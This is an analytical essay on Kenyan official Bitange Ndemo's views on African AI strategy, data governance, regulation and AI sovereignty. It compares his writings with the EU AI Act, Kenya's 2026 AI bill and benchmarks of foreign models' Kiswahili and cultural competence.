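# Bitange Ndemo on AI strategy and regulation in Africa

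## Who Bitange Ndemo is and what he has written about AI

Elijah Bitange Ndemo (born 4 December 1959) is a Kenyan professor of entrepreneurship. He was the top civil servant in Kenya's information ministry from 2005 to 2013, and Kenya's ambassador to Belgium and the European Union from 2022 until early 2026. Since 2022 he has published a few short pieces about AI in Africa. He wants the continent to have a common AI plan and data rules that don't stifle new products. In 2025 he and a co-author also wrote that Kenya should rely less on foreign companies for AI.

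Ndemo's AI pieces are each well under a thousand words, and in them he asserts more than he argues. What he did before writing them is useful context.

### From the ministry to Brussels

Ndemo studied finance and business in Minnesota and earned a doctorate in industrial economics at the University of Sheffield. In 2005, under President Mwai Kibaki, he became permanent secretary for information and communications, the highest civil-service post in the ministry.

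His best-known project there was an undersea cable. He retold the story at the GITEX Kenya technology summit in 2026, as reported in *Africa's AI Crossroads* (Raikundalia, 2026). Before 2009, no undersea fibre-optic cable served the East African coast, and international bandwidth cost between $3,500 and $7,500 per megabyte per month. The World Bank had commissioned a consortium of 23 countries to lay a cable, but after three years it had made little progress beyond meetings. With Kibaki's support, Ndemo withdrew Kenya from the regional scheme and negotiated directly with Etisalat, a telecoms company in the United Arab Emirates. The new cable, TEAMS, was 85 percent Kenyan-owned. It landed at Mombasa in June 2009, and the price of bandwidth fell to roughly $400.

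This is Ndemo's own account, retold by an entrepreneur who shares his views, and it probably gives the cable too much credit. Raikundalia counts the mobile money service M-Pesa among what followed, but M-Pesa started in 2007, two years before the cable landed. The claim that prices fell is better supported. Ndemo now draws a lesson for AI from the cable, which is to build the infrastructure first and trust that demand will follow.

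He also pushed the government to publish its own data. Kenya launched its Open Data Initiative in 2011. In *The Best Form of Data Governance Strategy for Africa is the Hybrid Model*, an interview with the think tank Centre for the Study of the Economies of Africa (CSEA), he called open data one of the most impactful decisions Kenya had made. He credited it with applications that give people access to data on disease outbreaks and on how the state allocates resources. Raikundalia says the data sat on servers in San Francisco, in breach of a colonial-era statute that was still in force. Technology hubs such as iHub and mLab also emerged in Nairobi while he was at the ministry.

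In 2013 he moved to the University of Nairobi, where he teaches entrepreneurship and studies how small firms use information technology. The nonprofit data.org's biography, *Bitange Ndemo, Ph.D*, lists him as a panel member at MIT's AI Policy Forum and on the OECD's expert panel on AI and blockchain. The OECD's own profile, *Bitange Ndemo*, describes him as a former member of its AI expert network and lists him as a board member of Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company that runs M-Pesa. The website of the Embassy of Kenya in Brussels also lists the Safaricom seat, but neither page gives dates for it. Safaricom has a direct interest in how strictly Kenya regulates data, so the connection is relevant when reading his views on regulation.

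Ndemo got the Brussels posting in 2022, under President Uhuru Kenyatta, and kept it when William Ruto took over later that year. Some web pages that still describe him as ambassador are out of date. On 21 January 2026 the president's office posted Joash Maangi, until then Kenya's envoy to Uganda, to Brussels with immediate effect, according to Capital FM's *Ruto reassigns Ababu Namwamba to Kampala in Foreign Service shake-up* (2026). The office gave the routine reason that serving ambassadors had completed their terms. Nation's *Ruto shuffles envoys to Uganda, UNON and makes new postings* states that Maangi was replacing Ndemo.

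The handover seems to have been slow. In August 2026 the EU's list of accredited diplomats, EEAS's *Diplomatic corps*, still had the placeholder "N.N." for the Kenyan ambassador, with the deputy, Daniel Tanui, in charge of the mission. The embassy's website still called Ndemo ambassador in June 2026. That month, Capital FM's *Over-regulation threatens Kenya’s digital finance ambitions, Ndemo* (2026) described him only as a professor at the University of Nairobi, which fits the January announcement. Raikundalia calls him "Ambassador" in an article from the same month, but former envoys commonly keep the title.

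### The blockchain and AI taskforce

Ndemo's first official work on AI came before any of his articles about it. In February 2018 the Kenyan government set up a taskforce on distributed ledgers and artificial intelligence. A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, is a record that many computers hold at once, so that nobody can quietly change an entry. Kondo (2018) reported in *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* that the group had a 192-page report by 21 November 2018. The taskforce handed it to the ICT minister, Joe Mucheru, eight months later. Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, described the handover on 25 July 2019 and named Ndemo as the taskforce's chairman.

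The fullest summary is Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya’s Blockchain adoption*, which says the taskforce had 14 members and its report had 12 recommendations and 123 pages. The report became about a third shorter between November and July. Most of the recommendations concerned blockchain. The taskforce wanted to use it for land records, fertiliser subsidies and counting votes, starting with elections to county assemblies. It also proposed that Kenya pilot a digital coin to raise money for infrastructure or to tackle unemployment.

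The taskforce's recommendations on AI look fairly thin. It wanted banks and the central bank to use AI, together with blockchain, to spot signs of fraud and check what financial institutions report. In agriculture, it wanted AI and data analysis to be used to detect food fraud, trace unsafe products and train farmers. It also hoped the two technologies would reduce misdiagnosis in medicine.

The taskforce often treated blockchain and AI as if they were one thing. It recommended both for fighting corruption because they "offer transparency and immutability". That is a fair description of a well-run ledger but a poor one of AI, because a model that flags suspicious payments can change with every retraining, and even its makers may struggle to explain why it flagged a given payment. The evidence on elections was also weak. The taskforce cited Sierra Leone as the first country to tally a presidential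 vote with blockchain, in 2018, although that country's electoral commission had publicly denied using it.

CNBC Africa's *Bitange Ndemo on why Africa should move quickly in adopting blockchain technologies* (2021) summarized the taskforce's report as a call to invest in AI infrastructure and skills and to regulate both AI and blockchain. One of the report's proposals was a regulatory sandbox for financial technology, where firms try out products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply to them. Ndemo returned to the idea of sandboxes in 2023.

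### The signed texts

According to data.org's biography, Ndemo writes two weekly columns, one in the Kenyan newspaper Business Daily and one for Nation online. He has therefore very likely written more about AI than the texts below, which are the ones with clear dates and authorship.

The earliest is his Business Daily column *Will Africa sustain AI momentum?*, published on 1 December 2022, the same week ChatGPT came out. Its examples predate chatbots: PapsAI, a Ugandan platform that speeds up cervical cancer screening, and Kenyan start-ups that help farmers detect pests and plant diseases. He asked for a continental blueprint to guide Africa's AI strategy and for an "enabling" legal environment.

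Two works on data governance followed in 2023. The first, *A Prototype Data Governance Framework for Africa* (Ndemo and Thegeya, 2023), is a February working paper for the African Economic Research Consortium, written with Aaron Thegeya, who worked at the firm Aliquot. It covers who may collect, share and reuse data, and it treats AI mainly as a reason to share more, because machine-learning systems predict better with more data, provided the data are accurate. Ndemo and Thegeya therefore propose a single African data market under "light-touch" regulation, with sandboxes.

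They also report a finding that makes light regulation harder to defend. In an experiment in Kenya, 64 percent of low-income participants chose the financial product with stronger data privacy even though it carried a 10 percent fee. They call for individual rights and accountability alongside the lighter rules.

Later in 2023, Ndemo published an open-access book, *Data Governance and Policy in Africa*, which he edited with Njuguna Ndung'u, Scholastica Odhiambo and Abebe Shimeles. In it, economists, lawyers, statisticians and technology experts discuss gaps in African data and in the use of existing data. Its chapters are evidence of Ndemo's own opinions only if he wrote them.

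In *Harnessing power of AI to unlock Africa’s linguistic diversity*, Ndemo (2024) argued that translation and speech recognition could serve speakers of the continent's more than 2,000 languages, and that Africa should seek investment from the EU more than aid. The article followed up a Brussels conference on AI and international development, where he had been a panellist and had run out of time to make his case. He posted it on LinkedIn before The Brief, a Kenyan outlet for diplomatic news, published it on 26 February 2024.

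The most recent is *AI sovereignty in Kenya* (Ndemo and Ragnet, 2025), a commentary of 20 September 2025 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, written with Marine Ragnet, a researcher at New York University. It sets out how Kenya could gain more control over the AI it uses, from data centres to schooling to rules on where sensitive data may be stored. One proposal is to keep sensitive health, financial and government data inside the country. This can be reconciled with the earlier use of servers in San Francisco for open data, because open data are meant for everyone to see and medical records are not. But in 2011 a foreign server was acceptable if it helped get something built, and Ndemo and Ragnet are much warier of such trade-offs in 2025.

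Reports of what he has said are weaker evidence. In June 2025 he spoke on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025), he argued that African governments were introducing data rules before they understood what data could do for people. A year later, at GITEX Kenya, he warned against over-regulating AI, according to Raikundalia.

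He gave a similar warning that month at a Bitcoin conference in Nairobi. Capital FM quotes him as saying "Innovation precedes regulation", but the quotation does not mention AI, and the next one is about digital money. The link to AI comes from the reporter's paraphrase. Ndemo may well have made that link himself, and it would fit what he said at GITEX.

### In what capacity he writes

Readers could easily mistake an ambassador's article about regulation for his government's position, particularly when he is accredited to the EU, whose technology rules African governments watch closely. Under the 2022 column, Ndemo listed his posts in Brussels but added that he had written it "at a personal level". The 2023 working paper avoids the confusion because he signed it from the University of Nairobi, though he was ambassador at the time.

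The other two are less clear about whether he was writing for the Kenyan government. He signed the language article as ambassador, with no disclaimer. The Brookings commentary also gives his diplomatic title, and the think tank's standard notice attributes the views to the authors alone. That notice separates the views from Brookings, but not from the Kenyan government.

Even so, all of these are best read as his own opinions. None is presented as Kenyan policy, and the Brookings piece criticises a Kenyan regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which serving diplomats are not usually instructed to do. That piece has two authors, though, and doesn't show who wrote what, so its claims belong to both. Since January 2026 he has spoken as a professor, which leaves little doubt that his views are his own.

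### A strategy is not a law

Ndemo asks for both AI strategies and laws, sometimes in neighbouring paragraphs. An AI strategy is a plan in which a government or regional body sets out what it wants from AI, what it will spend money on, and which ministry is responsible for what. It does not bind companies, whereas a law does and can be enforced by a regulator or a court. The taskforce's 2019 report was advice, not yet a strategy or a law. Mucheru promised to put it out for public comment and then send it to parliament.

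A Kenyan lender that uses AI to decide who gets a loan would break no rule by ignoring a fair-lending goal in a national strategy, but it may break the Data Protection Act of 2019 if it misuses applicants' personal data. The law firm White & Case notes that rules on data protection, competition and intellectual property often apply to AI systems even where no enforceable AI-specific law exists.

Onunga, writing in the African Journal of Information and Communication, finds that Kenya lacks a dedicated, legally binding framework for AI. In Onunga's view, the Data Protection Act gives important safeguards against harmful automated decisions but was not designed for the full range of AI risks.

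Ndemo's proposals include both strategy and regulation. The continental blueprint of 2022 would be a strategy, and so would most of what he and Ragnet want for data centres, universities and AI lessons in schools. A government can start on those by announcing and funding a plan. He and Ragnet also call for enforcing algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented checks of whom an automated system could harm and how. Enforcement requires a legal duty, set out in an act or in regulations under an existing one, because companies could otherwise decline to do the assessments.

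## A continental strategy and rules that leave room for innovation

### The 2022 column

Ndemo opened his December 2022 Business Daily column by saying that an AI revolution was quietly underway in Africa. To explain the technology, he described how a computer that has processed enough images of brain tumours can learn to detect one in a new scan, which helps doctors choose a treatment quickly. He wrote that critics doubted the momentum would last unless the continent rapidly built up its capacity, and he spent the rest of the column responding to them.

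His main scientific evidence was a study by Adeoye and colleagues of AI tools that predict cancer outcomes in Africa. Ndemo said several of these tools improved risk prediction and helped patients more than care without them. But he also reported that the researchers mostly studied high-income, well-resourced centres, and the larger benefit, in rural places with few specialists, was a projection.

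As Ndemo describes it, the study supports less than he wanted. It suggests that prediction tools help in hospitals that already have equipment and good records. A model developed on those hospitals' patients may do worse in a rural clinic, and an accurate prediction does little for a patient nobody can treat. The projection could still be right, because a tool can add more where there is no specialist. Only trials in such clinics would show whether it is, and Ndemo cited none.

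PapsAI, the Ugandan platform, is closer to the example Ndemo needed. It automates the examination of pap smears, which are samples of cervical cells that a technician normally checks by eye for signs of cancer. He wrote that it had dramatically improved detection and was saving lives, but he gave no detection rates or patient numbers. He was just as brief about Lima Labs, a Kenyan start-up that he credited with better and more accurate harvests, so neither example shows how well the product worked.

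He then named data, law, infrastructure and education as obstacles. Developers need a lot of data and often can't get it because of legal limits, poor quality, incompatible storage or the risk of breaches. Some of these problems had led governments to pass strict data protection laws. Ndemo thought some regulators had ended up stifling innovation as they struggled to balance the use of data against its protection.

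He wrote that barely 43 percent of Africa had a broadband connection. He suggested that telecoms companies could make rural networks profitable by investing in online marketplaces that link small rural businesses to buyers in cities. Hospitals, schools and farmers would then get affordable internet from the same networks, and people could learn new skills online, as many had during the Covid-19 pandemic.

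He gave no source for the 43 percent. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) puts internet penetration in Kenya alone at 40.8 percent in March 2024. The two numbers measure different things, but they suggest that he was right to treat connection as a serious constraint, even in a country with a strong technology sector.

In the column, Ndemo mainly called for a "comprehensive continental blueprint" to guide Africa's AI strategy, which pan-African institutions, universities, companies and governments would write together. He did not say what should be in it or who would pay for it. The request is slightly odd, given that he had pulled Kenya out of a 23-country cable scheme because it was making no progress. He seems to have felt the tension. At GITEX Kenya, according to Raikundalia, he urged African countries to build together and remarked that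 even nations with a history of centuries of bloody conflict had managed to create the European Union. Delays to a blueprint would also do less harm than delays to a cable, because countries can start on their own plans without waiting for it.

### The strategies that followed

Less than two years later, on 18 and 19 July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in Accra, according to KBC's *To unlock AI’s potential, Africa must bridge regulatory gap*. *AI Governance Landscape in the East African Region*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, calls it a "strategic blueprint" for all African nations. The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* says the strategy aims to balance innovation and regulation, and names infrastructure and governance as the main difficulties in carrying it out.

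That is close to what Ndemo had asked for, but the similarity doesn't show that he influenced it, because the idea was already in circulation. Mauritius published Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, as the technology law scholars Yilma and Mutung'u (2026) note in The Conversation, and over a dozen African states have since adopted some form of AI policy.

Kenya published its own strategy in March 2025. It has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four "enablers" (governance, talent, investment, and ethics and inclusion). The strategy covers all four of Ndemo's obstacles, but the government also wants Kenya to become Africa's leading hub for developing AI models. The plan starts with policy, infrastructure and training. Later steps include a national AI policy, research hubs and pilot projects.

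Choosing the right topics was probably easier than acting on them will be. The Global Center on AI Governance praises Kenya for assessing its starting point first and for setting some goals with deadlines. But it asks how African governments will enforce AI rules in sectors such as health when they have not managed to enforce their existing data protection laws. It also points out that many African countries are building AI strategies on older digital plans that they never carried out. If that is right, a blueprint will do little for the 57 percent without broadband unless somebody funds it.

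East Africa's regional plan is newer. On 1 April 2026, ministers of the East African Community, a bloc of eight countries that includes Kenya, adopted a declaration on AI in Kigali, according to Benamara (2026). The bloc's science and technology commission has led work on a strategy for 2026 to 2031. EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026) presents this strategy as a way to align national efforts and move past scattered uses of AI. New Vision reported that experts from all eight countries reviewed the text at a workshop in Kampala.

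ITWeb Africa's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy* describes the plan as validated, but validation by experts precedes adoption by governments. On 17 November 2026, the strategy was still a draft before ministers, according to Whitehead (2026) in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*.

Ndemo and Ragnet had argued for this kind of cooperation in 2025. They wanted Kenya to integrate its AI policies with its neighbours', share assets and negotiate with more weight abroad. Waitathu reports in *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* that COMESA, a larger trade bloc to which Kenya also belongs, is developing its own AI frameworks. The risk now may be too many plans, because Kenyan officials could soon have to reconcile a national document, two regional ones and a continental one.

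### Does his position on regulation hold together?

Ndemo has never opposed all regulation of AI. In 2019 the taskforce he chaired called for the state to regulate it, arguing that effective rules would balance protecting citizens with private-sector innovation, according to South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain*. In the 2022 column he called an "enabling" legal environment essential. He added that AI systems would need public trust, which meant dealing with ethical questions about fair, secure and inclusive use. He proposed doing this through "collaboration and involvement", which leaves open whether a company that ignores fairness should face any penalty.

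Ndemo's argument in the February 2024 language article is harder to follow. He wrote that AI products based on African art, music and literature would create jobs and calm fears that AI destroys them, and that for this reason "AI regulation could now derail innovation". New jobs are a reason to want innovation, but they don't show that regulation would stop it, and he named no rule that had done so. In the same article, he called ethical and legal frameworks imperative for protecting privacy, security and cultural diversity, and listed "robust regulatory frameworks" among the things Africa needs.

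In 2025, Ndemo and Ragnet were more specific. They called for enforcing algorithmic impact assessments for "high-risk" AI systems, to make those systems more transparent and accountable. They also suggested public AI registries, where anyone could see which systems are in use. They did not say which systems count as high-risk, who would carry out the assessments, or what would happen to a company if its system failed.

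They wrote in the 2025 commentary that the "unchecked enforcement powers" of Kenya's data protection commissioner must be revised "to enforce citizens' rights better". "Unchecked" normally means that a regulator has too much power and needs closer oversight by courts or parliament. That reading fits Ndemo's complaint in 2022 about regulators who stifle innovation. But the aim of enforcing rights better suggests a regulator that does too little, which fits the rest of the commentary, where the main concern is protecting Kenyans. The text doesn't make clear which meaning they intended, and the two would lead to opposite reforms.

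Wanting innovation first and regulation later would reconcile Ndemo's positions, but this fits his remarks on stage better than his signed texts. At GITEX Kenya, held on 19–21 May 2026 (Kaye, 2026, *AI EVERYTHING KENYA X GITEX KENYA summit launches in Nairobi*), his message was not to over-regulate AI and not to "kill the baby before it's born", according to Raikundalia's report. In his signed texts, he already treated law as essential in 2022, and in 2025 he and Ragnet did not suggest delaying impact assessments.

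A change of mind explains even less. Ndemo would have had to favor stricter rules by 2025 and looser ones again by 2026, and that still wouldn't explain why he took both sides in a single 2024 article. Ragnet's influence might explain why the 2025 proposals are stricter, but Ndemo shares responsibility for them.

The kind of rule explains more of what Ndemo signed than the alternatives do. In 2022 he objected to regulators restricting the use of data. In 2025 he and Ragnet proposed scrutiny of high-risk systems, which would leave most products alone. Someone can consistently hold that a farmer's weed detector needs no permit and that software deciding who gets a loan needs a check. This reading has gaps, because the 2024 warning was about "AI regulation" in general, and keeping sensitive data inside Kenya, which he and Ragnet also want, is a restriction on data.

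### The EU AI Act and what Ndemo says about it

"High-risk" is also the central category of the EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. It bans those with unacceptable risk, such as systems that score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or rates a borrower's creditworthiness. Before selling such systems, their makers must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Providers of limited-risk systems mainly have to be open about them, for example by telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry no new duties.

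The Act's timetable is less settled than its tiers. The bans have applied since February 2025, and most of the other rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing large parts of the Act as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's technology laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules could start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree before any date changed. Musoni and Mabika, in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, argue that the proposal raised doubts about how practical the Act is, and so about how useful it is to African governments hoping to learn from it.

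Ndemo was based in Brussels while the EU finished the Act, but he gives no opinion of it in his signed articles on AI. In 2022 and 2025 he mentioned neither the EU's AI rules nor those of the United States, which has no comparable federal law. In 2024 he discussed the EU only as an investment partner. Raikundalia, not Ndemo, complains about committees that study what Brussels and Washington have done in the article about Ndemo's GITEX appearance. Two advocates of the High Court of Kenya wrote *How EU law will impact AI regulation in Africa*, which appeared in Business Daily, the newspaper that carries Ndemo's column.

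His proposals with Ragnet resemble the Act, which also requires impact assessments for some high-risk systems and sets up a public database of such systems. They may have borrowed these ideas from the Act, or the ideas may have been common by 2025 among people who work on AI policy.

### Kenya's AI bill

On 19 February 2026 the Kenyan Senate published a bill, sponsored by nominated senator Karen Nyamu, that would turn similar ideas into law. Less than two weeks earlier, according to iAfrica, the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality.

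The bill has the same four tiers as the EU Act, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). A new AI Commissioner would decide which tier a system belongs to. Software that decides who gets a loan would probably be high-risk, because finance is on the bill's list of critical sectors. If so, the lender would have to assess the software's risks and effects on human rights before using it, and reduce any harm it found. The lender would also have to keep its datasets and documentation, be able to explain the software's decisions, and let a qualified person override them where they affect people's rights. The Commissioner would enter the system in a public register.

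A lender that skipped the assessment could face a fine of up to five million shillings (a little under $40,000), up to two years in prison for those responsible, or both. Directors who knew and failed to act with due diligence would also be guilty.

The bill therefore contains the impact assessments and public register that Ndemo and Ragnet wanted, as well as the regulatory sandboxes that Ndemo and Thegeya had recommended in 2023. But its list of critical sectors includes agriculture as well as healthcare, so a company like Lima Labs could fall into the high-risk tier alongside PapsAI. The EU Act has no such category for farming, and the Act itself sets only fines, while the bill includes prison terms. Ndemo gave his warning at GITEX Kenya about seven weeks after the bill's first reading on 2 April, though Raikundalia does not report that he mentioned the bill.

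### For and against copying Europe

The two advocates in Business Daily make the commercial case for following the EU. They argue that companies that want to sell in Europe tend to apply European standards everywhere, and that many African countries passed privacy laws after the EU adopted its data protection regulation in 2016. They expect the same to happen with AI, and think that firms which adapt early could gain an advantage. Steyn (2023), in *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act can be a blueprint for African tech*, also recommended the Act as a model because it defines AI precisely and combines powerful technology with strong supervision. The Standard's *Right policy will make AI real tool for development in Africa* adds a fairness argument for tiers, which avoid treating a customer-service chatbot like a system that influences medical decisions.

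Market access is a weaker reason for Kenya to adopt rules like the EU's than it seems. A Kenyan company that sells in Europe has to meet the EU's rules whatever Kenyan law says, and one that sells only to Kenyan farmers won't gain European customers by following similar rules at home. Similar laws would save some duplicated paperwork for companies that operate in both places. Legal certainty is a better reason, since a company can plan around a known list of duties, but a simpler Kenyan law could provide that too.

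Cost is the most common objection. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, notes that most AI in Kenya consists of imported models that local developers adapt, and that even well-resourced European companies complain about the cost of complying. He would exempt start-ups with a turnover below 100 million shillings from full audits and ask them only for simplified disclosures. That seems sensible for a crop-yield app but riskier for software that reads cancer tests, because a missed tumour is just as serious when the developer is small. The exemption would need an exception for high-risk uses.

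Yilma and Mutung'u object on different grounds. They agree that Africa needs AI legislation and don't think the EU's approach is inherently bad, but they argue that it presupposes well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. Many African countries have passed data protection laws but have no oversight body, or one without the resources to enforce them. An AI law modelled on Europe's could also go unenforced. They want governments to find out first how companies and public services are using AI in Africa, who controls the data and who bears the harm when a system fails.

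Yilma and Mutung'u say governments should seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare until better rules exist. One of their examples is cervical cancer screening, for which countries including Rwanda and Ethiopia have used AI without adequate regulation. Ndemo used the same application in 2022 to show what Africa could gain from AI. Both positions have merit. An unreliable system can tell a woman with cancer that she is healthy, but a ban could leave her with no test at all if there is nobody to read the slide. Checking each system on local patients before clinics use it seems better than either a ban or no restrictions, but this requires a regulator able to do the checking, which Yilma and Mutung'u say is missing.

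Musoni and Mabika take a middle position. They argue that Africa should set its own agenda and adapt only the parts of EU law that suit it, particularly impact assessments for systems such as biometric identification.

### Whether to wait

Other critics think Kenya should not write an AI law yet. Antony Ndolo, Kavengi Kitonga, Lynda Ouma and Paul Amayo made this case in 2024 in Mwanaspoti's *Why Kenya should delay AI laws*, in response to an earlier bill that would have created a professional society to license and regulate robotics and AI. They wrote that Kenya had plenty of start-up activity but no industry to regulate, and that it lacked data, affordable computing power, infrastructure and trained people. They concluded that "regulation must follow strategy" and proposed a pause on new bills. In the meantime, Kenya could use ethics boards, the communications regulator's sandbox and existing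 consumer and data protection laws, and amend those laws where they fell short.

This is close to the position Ndemo took on stage, but better argued, because Ndolo and colleagues say what should protect people in the meantime. The strategy of March 2025 has since met their condition, at least on paper. But they also wanted a robust industry first, and it is hard to tell when a country has one.

In October 2026 the Senate's technology committee rejected Nyamu's bill because it considered the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young sector (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Ngugi found the worry reasonable, given the thin margins of Kenyan start-ups, but noted that the rejection left the gap in the law open. By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation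 wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). A committee's recommendation does not end a bill by itself, but this one has little chance of passing in its present form.

So the law that was supposed to follow a strategy now has to wait for a policy as well. The delay matters more for Ndemo and Ragnet's impact assessments than for a blueprint, because the assessments need a law behind them. Kenya's Data Protection Act is a partial substitute, since it already requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. That should cover a lender's credit scores, but an assessment of how a company handles patients' data won't necessarily show whether its software misses tumours.

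## Dependence on foreign AI and how to reduce it

### The 2025 argument

Most of the Brookings commentary is about who owns the AI that Kenyans use. Ndemo and Ragnet write that existing systems often have "foreign cultures and values embedded in their code", so AI "will never work seamlessly with the local context". They add that Kenyans generate vast amounts of data, which foreign companies often control and profit from. They call this "digital colonization", comparing it to how colonial powers treated a country's resources, and see it as a major threat to Kenya's autonomy. They conclude that Kenya needs a baseline of domestic ownership, inclusivity and sustainability.

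The goal is AI sovereignty, a country's ability to make its own decisions about AI through control of infrastructure, data, skills and rules. Ndemo and Ragnet say foreign capital and partnerships will still be valuable, and that sovereignty isn't isolationism. They don't ask Kenya to build a frontier model to compete with OpenAI's or Google's. They would probably accept a Kenyan hospital using a foreign model, as long as Kenyans controlled the patient records and could replace the model if it worked badly.

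They don't specify what Kenyans should own, or how much of it. A share in a data centre, a farmer's right to her own records and a locally trained model are very different things to pay for. The premises also need different remedies, because somebody has to adapt a badly fitting model whoever owns it, and a better model won't bring back profits that go abroad.

### Do foreign models fit Kenya badly?

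Strictly speaking, a language model's values come from its training text and the people who rate its answers, not from its code. But the worry has some support. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five GPT models with international surveys. The values in all five models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

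Prompting can bring newer models' answers somewhat closer to local opinion. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 groups, including English-speaking Kenyans. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible gap), GPT-5.4's default answers were about 0.34 away on average. Telling it the user's country barely helped. Asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer cut the gap to 0.27, and Kenya was among the countries where this worked best. The gap could hardly reach zero, because the model gives a single answer to each question and people within a group disagree. Still, GPT-5.4 seems able to predict Kenyan opinion better than its default answers suggest.

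The best test of language, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, November 2026), tested 121 models on 135 questions about Kiswahili, based mainly on Kenyan school materials. One question was how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in *fedha* (one). The strongest models scored above 90 percent. The team didn't test any teachers, but experts it consulted thought a trained Kenyan lower-primary teacher would score roughly 80 to 90 percent.

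Models small enough to run on a phone or tablet did far worse, averaging 47 percent in English and 24 percent in Kiswahili. The best of them, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 92 percent in English but 52 percent in Kiswahili.

"Never" is therefore too strong. The best foreign models handle basic Kiswahili about as well as a teacher, and a model's size matters more than where it was made. But Ndemo and Ragnet's complaint still holds for a school without reliable internet, because the models it could run offline are the weakest in Kiswahili.

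Even the high scores probably overstate how well the models handle Kiswahili, because Lelièvre and colleagues asked their questions in English and tested facts about Kiswahili, not conversation in it. When Kenya's AI safety institute tested models with Kiswahili prompts, the models misread some prompts and mixed English into some answers, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Kiswahili is also one of the easier African languages for models. Of the 14 compared in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), it had the most resources and consistently the best results.

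Knowing a language is different from knowing a culture. In *AfriNORM*, Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026) wrote 65 multiple-choice questions on the norms of the Yoruba, a people of West Africa, such as whether a young man must greet an elder first. GPT-5 got 98 percent right in English and 89 percent in Yoruba. Each question had one wrong answer based on general common sense and another that distorted the local custom. GPT-5's errors in Yoruba were mostly confusions about the custom itself. It almost never chose the common-sense answers, which it should have favoured if foreign values were the main problem.

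That is only a small pilot, and multiple choice may make models look better than they are. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found that models could be fluent in Igbo, a Nigerian language, without knowing much about Igbo culture, and concluded that multiple-choice tests let pattern-matching pass for understanding.

A foreign model can also be useful in Kenya if local staff adapt the product built on it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to warn clinicians of likely mistakes. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and details of how Penda works. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those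 without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

A randomized trial of the tool had less encouraging results. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found that it improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed for about 2 percent of patients with or without it, with no significant difference.

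Developers can also adapt the model itself. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a mid-sized model, based on the Chinese Qwen family, that was trained further on African languages and then on mathematics in Swahili. It solved 79 percent of a set of Swahili maths problems, compared with 68 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is an old model and lost some points for how it formatted its answers, but the result suggests that adaptation can achieve a lot without the budget needed to build a frontier model.

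Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that some Kenyan researchers want African governments to build on Chinese open-source models. A downloaded model can run on Kenyan servers and will keep working even if its maker withdraws from the country, but Kenya would still depend on somebody else for the next version.

### Who profits from the data

The premise about data is stronger. In *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, Salami (2024) traces the problem to foreign ownership of the platforms and networks that Africans use. For example, Facebook's Free Basics programme offered people free internet access while collecting data about them. Salami argues that the profits from such data often leave the continent.

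Still, colonial powers took resources by force, whereas Facebook's users get something in return. Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah* quotes a participant in a Kenyan workshop describing the bargain: "we can't pay for them, so we pay for them with data". That sounds like a poor deal that people accept because they lack alternatives. Domestic ownership alone wouldn't improve it, because a Kenyan company could offer the same terms.

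### Infrastructure and skills

Ndemo and Ragnet want Kenya to invest in fibre-optic networks, data centres, cloud services and edge computing, which means processing data on or near the user's device. They suggest building in stages, with partners. Kenya could, for example, begin by hosting hospital records locally, then add chips to run existing models, and buy enough chips to train its own only if there is demand. This approach is more cautious than the lesson Ndemo draws from the TEAMS cable, and it suits AI better because chips become outdated much faster than cables.

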